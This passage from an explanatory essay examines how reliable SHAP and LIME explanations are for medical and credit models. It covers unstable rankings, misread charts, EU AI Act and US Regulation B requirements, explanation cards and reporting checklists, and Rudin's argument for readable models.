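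The explanations did help the researchers examine their model. Its predictions before surgery depended partly on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One is a major trauma centre, whose patients are more prone to low oxygen, so the feature made sense for these two hospitals but would mean little at a third. The researchers also asked four anaesthesiologists to list the factors they consider. The lists broadly agreed with the model's ranking, but for predictions before surgery the doctors ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth. Neither was important in the model, because the hospitals' records captured both conditions poorly. A doctor who took the low ranking as medical evidence would wrongly conclude that lung disease hardly affects a patient's breathing.

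### Heart attacks and four rankings

Another model trained on the same records as the two hospitals' model could have ranked the risk factors differently. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) show this in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* with data on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, LightGBM and a support vector machine to identify which people had had a heart attack. All four models used the same ten features and were about equally accurate.

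SHAP ranked body mass index as the third most important of ten features in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine, and last in the other two models. The rankings of alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also varied between models. In the decision tree, five of the ten features had SHAP values close to zero. Salih and colleagues write that the models agreed on the top three features, but this can't be quite right if body mass index was third only in LightGBM.

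For one person, LIME showed alcohol consumption raising the predicted risk of a heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, but lowering it in the decision tree and LightGBM. A doctor advising this person about drinking could therefore find support for either view, depending on which model they chose.

If a paper reported only the LightGBM results, readers would think that body mass index was among the main risk factors in these data, although the other models were about as accurate.

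Salih and colleagues attribute part of the problem to collinearity. Most of the features in their data were correlated, including high cholesterol and body mass index. This explanation fits the results on retrained models, but the case study doesn't isolate the effect of collinearity, because they changed the type of model but not the correlations. A direct test would compare the rankings before and after removing one of two correlated features.

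Salih and colleagues used a survey of airline passengers to demonstrate two remedies for unstable feature rankings. In outline, an analyst removes the top feature, retrains the model, sees how the remaining features change places, and repeats the procedure. The first remedy is a score, the normalized movement rate, which summarises how much the order changes. A lower value means a more stable ranking, and the rate was 0.231 for LightGBM and 0.445 for the decision tree. The second uses the changes to produce a new ranking, and it moved one feature of the LightGBM model from 15th place to fifth. Because every step trains a new model, these methods show how the data constrain the ranking but don't explain the particular model that a hospital has installed.

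Salih and colleagues also advise users to look at the order of the features rather than the size of their SHAP values. That seems backwards when features have nearly equal values.

### Underscores in discharge summaries

Each feature in a table of patient data has a clear medical meaning. Models trained on clinical notes are harder to explain because their features are single words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to classify whether each patient's stay had been longer than the median. The paper discusses both SHAP and LIME, but its experiments used only LIME.

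The researchers collected the ten highest-ranked items from the explanations of 20 summaries. The most frequent items included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". The researchers had to filter out such items before medical words like "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder) dominated the list.

Miok and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the explanations, but the fault may lie in the model. They also removed the ten items from each summary one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two removals, much more than when they removed random items, so LIME had found items the model relied on. The underscores in this database replace names, dates and other personal details, and a longer stay may produce more of them. If the model uses them as a sign of a long stay, the developers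 need to know that, and filtering the list would hide it. Filtering out "no" is also risky, because "no fever" and "fever" mean opposite things.

After the first three or four words were removed, removing more made little difference, so a doctor who reads all ten items would spend most of the time on words that hardly affect the prediction.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote a short note about a woman with chest pain and had LIME delete random words from it. For 86 of the 500 altered notes, the model still predicted a probability above 75% for a long stay. One of these notes ended with "Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." LIME fits its explanation to the model's predictions on such fragments. SHAP explainers that delete or mask words also rely on predictions for unrealistic text, just as altering tabular data can produce a newborn who weighs 82 kg.

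The experiment shows less than it might because the researchers don't report the prediction for the intact note. If that was also about 78%, the missing words may not have affected the prediction. The note also describes a heart patient, although the model was trained only on patients with kidney stones. Miok and colleagues also list instability as a problem, but they didn't run LIME repeatedly on the same text to measure it.

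The task is another weakness, because the model classifies a stay from its discharge summary, which hospital staff write when the patient is about to leave. The summary can mention everything that prolonged the stay, and the model's explanations come too late to help anyone plan for beds.

### SHAP in the medical literature

Reviews confirm that SHAP is common in medicine, though they measure its use only loosely. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, call it the dominant explanation method in their field. They also find that most models for predicting delirium, a state of confusion that can follow surgery, include no explanation analysis, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations.

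*A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 papers selected from 1,578 search results. Only about 19 of the 43 (44%) proposed to validate their explanations with people. The share may be lower across the field, because the reviewers kept the papers they considered most relevant and discarded those with imprecisions. The survey can't show how common SHAP is in medical prediction papers, since "SHAP" was one of the search terms.

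Neither figure counts the papers that check whether their SHAP rankings are stable, or those that present importance as cause. Practice varies between papers. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool* (2026), which predicts deaths among elderly patients with low blood oxygen after surgery, concludes that SHAP "enhanced the model's interpretability and clinical relevance". SHAP can make a model easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the model's features more relevant to treatment.

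*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* interprets its SHAP results much more cautiously. It uses data from 233 patients who had weight-loss surgery, 147 of whom were in remission from diabetes. The most important feature was the percentage of weight that patients had regained. The researchers state that SHAP values reflect associations in the model and don't imply causes, and that the feature rankings should only be used to generate hypotheses. They also recalculated the SHAP values on 200 random resamples of the training data, and the same five features ranked highest in 70% of them.

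The researchers also acknowledge a problem that SHAP can't fix. Many of the features date from the same interview as the outcome, and one of them, the current level of the blood-sugar marker HbA1c, is part of the definition of remission, so a high SHAP value for it is close to a tautology. The best model had an AUROC of 0.889 on a test set of only 23 patients. When the researchers removed the features that were too close to the outcome, the AUROC fell to 0.760. The best model for the more useful task of predicting remission before surgery reached 0.707 in cross-validation.

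Even so, the paper doesn't always follow its own advice. It attributes one patient's low predicted chance of remission, 24% compared with a starting value of 38.5%, to poor eating habits, regained weight and "persisting hyperglycemia". But the patient's HbA1c was 5.5%, well below the paper's own threshold of 6.5% for remission. The starting value is also much closer to the share of patients who were not in remission (36.9%) than to the share who were (63.1%). The chart may therefore show the probability of *not* being in remission. If so, every attribution has the opposite meaning and the medical explanation is wrong. The example shows how readily people can fit a medical story to a list of attributions.

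### From single cases to patients' care

The pneumonia study is enough to prove that an accurate model can learn a pattern that is unsafe to act on. But a hospital can't use that one case to estimate how likely its own model is to contain such a pattern. Researchers have more reason to publish a startling failure than a model whose curves all looked sensible, so the published cases aren't a random sample. Even a hundred of them wouldn't give a failure rate without the number of models checked. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to examine a random sample of clinical models, all in the same way.

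None of the studies in this section, including the favourable ones, measured whether patients did better because their doctors saw an explanation. Few systems have reached the stage of clinical use where this could be measured. In *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), the University of Washington said the team planned to refine the system further before hospitals could use it in operating rooms. Wang and colleagues (2026) report that machine-learning models in anaesthesiology are still largely unused at the bedside. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) still used past records, so its model's predictions couldn't affect anybody's treatment.

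*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* (2023), a review, describes a randomised trial that measured an effect on care. Wijnberge and colleagues tested software that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients whose doctors had the warnings spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes for patients who got standard care. The trial tested the warning system as a whole, so it doesn't show that explanations would add any benefit. Researchers could use the same design to test SHAP by giving both groups of doctors the warnings and only one group the explanations.

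### Validation or explanation

Some critics think hospitals should ask for trials like this one instead of explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies to seven criticisms. One comes from Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but doubt that they help with a single patient. They argue that a doctor often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. If they are right, validation is a better basis for trusting a prediction. Other critics say so explicitly, and argue that an effective model can be a black box because doctors already prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons.

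Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that a hospital can demand both. They point out that trials are slow and expensive, and often include patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. Doctors accept not knowing how some drugs work, but that doesn't make ignorance desirable. Hospitals also already let only trained specialists operate complex devices such as X-ray machines.

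The pneumonia model is a good test of this dispute because the usual validation would have missed its problem. Developers normally check a model on past patients it has not seen. The asthma patients among them had also gone to intensive care and survived, so the asthma rule would have made the model look more accurate. Testing the model at another hospital would not have helped if that hospital treated asthma patients the same way. Caruana (2017) makes this point in a talk with an imaginary model trained on a million patients, which he considers unsafe until an expert can understand and edit it, even though its AUROC is 0.95.

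A randomised trial is a stronger test, since the model's advice would decide who goes home. But it would reveal the fault only by harming people, and might not reveal it at all. Suppose each arm has 10,000 pneumonia patients, and those with asthma die at the rates in the earlier example.

| | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 patients without asthma | 950 | 750 |
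| 500 patients with asthma | 25 | 100 |
| All patients | 975 | 850 |

The trial would show 125 fewer deaths, although the model caused 75 additional deaths among people with asthma. The researchers would notice the harm only if they analysed these patients separately, and the model's asthma curve would give them a reason to do so.

This supports Cinà and colleagues but doesn't refute Ghassemi and colleagues. Developers found the asthma rule by examining a whole model with time to investigate, which is the general use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. Their doubt concerns a doctor looking at one patient's list of attributions. Cinà and colleagues reply that this doubt applies mainly to images, where a highlighted area doesn't show what the software recognised in it. In medical records, they argue, a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on body mass index and glucose may be able to judge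 whether it is sensible.

That reply needs evidence from doctors, and the experiments so far give it little support. In interviews by Haas and colleagues, most clinicians wrongly thought that a SHAP chart gave information about a prediction's accuracy. A small negative value for asthma in a pneumonia patient's SHAP chart would look harmless to a doctor in a hurry. A doctor who did find it odd would still need to know how the hospitals in the training data had treated their patients.

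## What the law asks of explanations and what can be reported with them

The law may require a hospital or bank to explain a prediction even if the explanation helps no one. The main EU and US rules on this set out what the recipient should learn, but none mentions SHAP. An organisation that relies on SHAP therefore has to argue that SHAP's output meets these rules.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, separates *providers*, who develop an AI system, from *deployers*, who use it. When a hospital buys a risk model, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Günther and colleagues point out that the vendor's instructions must also, where applicable, include information that helps deployers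 do this. A SHAP chart could be part of that information, but the vendor would have to explain what the values mean, since clinicians have misread such charts.

Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Recital 171, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output.

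SHAP explains a model's output, which is only part of a decision. If a bank refuses every applicant with a predicted default risk above 20%, a refused applicant needs to know about this cut-off and whether a loan officer could have overruled it, but a list of SHAP values includes neither.

Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, that annex includes credit assessment, while medical devices are among the products with separate rules. The rejected mortgage applicant can therefore invoke Article 86, but a patient whose doctor uses a risk model sold as a medical device generally can't.

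The right also applies only where no other EU law provides it. Günther and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) already requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which SHAP values don't show.

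*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Article 13 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording it already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Chapter III, Section 1, don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk and nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86. Still, a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs already covers how businesses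 should respond to such requests.

SHAP may not satisfy the law even when both articles apply. Günther and colleagues (2025) found it hard to imagine that current post-hoc explanations of single cases could be appropriate under the act, because without further assurances such explanations aren't informative about complex models. But their conclusion depends on a mathematical definition of information, and a court might accept less.

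### Credit and clinical software in the US

US credit law is more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the rejection. A lender can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

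The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In this invented scorecard, the choice changes the main reason:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
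|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Credit history | 15 | 30 | 32 |

This applicant loses the most points on debts when compared with all applicants (20, against 15 for credit history), but on credit history when compared with those who narrowly passed (17, against 12 for debts).

A scorecard is an additive model, so these gaps are the applicant's interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed. The two comparisons differ only in their background data. The commentary is older than SHAP, but it comes closer than the AI Act to accepting what SHAP computes. It also allows other methods if their results are substantially similar. A lender with a black-box model would find it hard to show this similarity, because the model has no separate points for each factor to compare with the SHAP values.

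In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The bureau can withdraw the circular, which is guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

The main legal question for clinical software is whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

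This is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain, so a vendor can still sell a black box that meets the requirements for devices. The act doesn't name SHAP or any other method. A list of SHAP values provides at most part of the basis for a recommendation, because a doctor can't check the size of the values.

### A plot that rises while the prediction falls

Günther and colleagues propose *explanation cards*, which add information about how far an explanation holds and what a reader can conclude from it. Their medical example is a model that predicts whether a patient has chronic heart disease. A positive score means "sick".

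A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In a dependence plot, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while a 53-year-old has a value of zero. A doctor could easily conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were ten years older, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

Neither has to be true. Günther and colleagues examined one patient and the 50 most similar cases, and again the SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age. But when they changed only this patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell as age rose.

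The plot shows only the SHAP value of age, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. Suppose a model has two features, and chest pain during exercise (exercise-induced angina) raises its score more in younger patients. These are invented values for a patient with angina:

| | At age 43 | At age 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of age | −0.2 | 0 |
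| SHAP value of angina | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Model's score | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Age's value rises by 0.2, but angina's falls by 0.3, so the score falls by 0.1. In the heart data, the SHAP values for angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who all had it, so other features influenced them. An additive model doesn't have this problem. When Günther and colleagues trained one from trees with a single split each, the plot matched the change in the prediction exactly.

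### What the card adds

The card describes a region of similar patients, using the range of each feature among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. In one full card, for a man with a score of 0.565, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and cholesterol of 157 to 325, among other limits.

For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patients in this region. It also shows two dotted lines that bound how the prediction changes when the feature changes. To find the lines for age, the software takes each patient $i$ in the region, changes the age to $a$ and runs the model again:

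$$c_i(a)=\phi_i+f(\text{patient } i \text{ at age } a)-f(\text{patient } i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the patient's SHAP value for age and $f$ is the model's score. If a 50-year-old has a SHAP value of −0.1 and his score would be 0.15 higher at age 60, his curve passes through +0.05 at 60. The dotted lines show the highest and lowest of these curves at each age.

If the lines are close together, the plot roughly shows how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the plot "cannot be related to the prediction behavior", Günther and colleagues write, so a doctor should disregard it when judging how a change in age would affect the prediction. The lines were far apart for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, so a doctor could have seen the mistake from the card.

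Somebody still has to decide how far apart is too far. A region that includes men from 29 to 62 is also a loose definition of "similar", though a smaller region might contain too few cases. The software calculates the bounds from the cases already in the region, so they may not hold for a new patient who falls into it. A doctor interested only in the current patient could use a simpler chart of the model's score for him at each age.

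The cards also fill a gap in the theory. If a developer guarantees that each SHAP value varies by no more than a stated amount within the region, the prediction can't vary by more than the sum of these amounts. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values with a sufficiently tight guarantee are informative, even if the model could be any decision tree. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, amounts that sum to 49 percentage points are tight enough, although a similar patient's risk could then be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

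Cards are easier to write for counterfactuals. In a credit example, the card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 German marks. The card also states that the advice holds for larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. This is much closer to what the rejected mortgage applicant wants to know than a list of SHAP values is.

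Another card, for a model that predicts income, shows why such limits matter. Its advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but this holds only if the person doesn't go on to a higher degree. Both models are single decision trees, so Günther and colleagues could read the limits directly from the split points, but a bank whose model has a thousand trees would have to do more work to find them.

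### Reporting how the values were calculated

A card concerns one explanation. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions:

- the model and the exact output
- what counts as a feature, and how the chart displays it
- the background data
- the value function
- the sampling method
- the mathematical properties that hold
- the size of the sample, the random seeds and the uncertainty
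- a check that the explanation changes when the model or its training data are scrambled
- measures of faithfulness and stability
- known weaknesses that apply to the study

They offer it as a proposal, not as an adopted standard. This information, or the repeated runs that Hwang and colleagues recommend, would have made several of the errors in earlier sections easier to notice.

| What to report | An error it would reveal | An error it would miss | Cost |
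|---|---|---|---|
| The exact output | A chart of the chance of *no* remission that readers take for the chance of remission | Noise from sampling | One line |
| Background data and value function | A zero for age because everyone in the background is over 65 | A false pattern in the model | A few lines |
| Five runs with their spread | Two different lists of main reasons for the same loan applicant | A value that is stable but misleading | Up to five times the computing time |
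| An explanation card | A plot that rises while the prediction falls | A false pattern in the model, as with asthma | Thousands of model runs |

The computing time depends on the model. With 50 similar patients, 13 features and 20 values tried for each feature, the software must run the model 13,000 times to draw the dotted lines and also calculate SHAP values for all 50 patients.

Researchers should report the background data and the value function first, because doing so takes almost no effort and nobody can interpret a SHAP value without them. Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for an explanation to depend on the background data, and a failure only if researchers omit which data they used or present one choice as the only right one.

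A completed checklist can still give false reassurance. Sarpong and Commey's one-paragraph sample report for a credit-risk model with 14 features gives the output (probability of default), the method (interventional Tree SHAP with 1,000 background cases), and the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio (0.71). It also states that there is no sampling error because the calculation is exact, but a different sample of 1,000 background cases could give different values. The report includes a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, although both are on the checklist.

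### Will the recipients understand it?

Researchers can use seeds and value functions to repeat a calculation, but most rejected applicants can't interpret these details. Günther and colleagues want to require providers to state in plain language which conclusions an explanation supports, instead of leaving users to work this out. The user studies support this proposal, since even data scientists misread ordinary SHAP charts.

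However, the SHAP card is more complicated than the chart it is meant to correct, because it shows a cloud of dots, a fitted line and two bounds for every feature. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that its content is more technical than the loan card's and leave user studies to future work. Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary between runs, but did not test whether applicants or doctors can read a table of ranges. Sarpong and Commey's checklist is primarily for authors and reviewers.

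A hospital could test the card before adopting it by showing some doctors the ordinary dependence plot and others the card with widely separated lines, then asking both groups what would happen to the prediction if the patient were ten years older. The correct answer here is that the plot doesn't show it. If doctors with the card gave that answer no more often than the others, the extra lines would only make the chart harder to read.

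### The case for requiring readable models

All of these proposals keep the black-box model. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on organisations to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Günther and colleagues quote her as saying that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it doesn't, it is wrong for some people, who can't tell that it is wrong for them. This applies most directly to methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. SHAP values, if calculated exactly, add up to the model's prediction. Mistakes usually come from readers drawing conclusions that the values don't support, such as that the predicted risk rises with age.

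She also disputes that high-stakes decisions need black boxes for accuracy. She argues that readable models can usually do about as well when the data are tables of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few if-then rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The comparisons of EBMs with black boxes partly support her, since the gap was often tiny but sometimes large enough to matter.

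Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. This would be difficult to enforce, because a vendor that wants to sell a black box has little reason to look hard for a readable alternative. She also suggests a milder rule requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

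The milder rule seems worth adopting. A vendor that has already prepared its data would only have to train one or two more models. The hospital could ask why it should accept a black box if the readable model were just as accurate, and if it were less accurate, the hospital would at least know by how much. Neither the AI Act nor the US rules contain such a requirement. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, but it doesn't require a model they can read.

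Critics of a general requirement can reply that some tasks don't allow readable models. A radiologist, for example, would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel of an X-ray. Rudin answers that developers can build image models that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. But a radiologist would still have to work out why the software scored two patches of lung as similar.

A hospital can't replace the model inside a vendor's product, which is a good reason for it to use SHAP today. But this is a weak objection to a legal requirement, because the requirement could apply to the vendor, as Article 13 does. Large hospitals could also make a readable model a condition of purchase.

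Legislators would still have to define "readable", because a rule based only on model type would accept even an additive model with thousands of terms, like the hospital readmission model.
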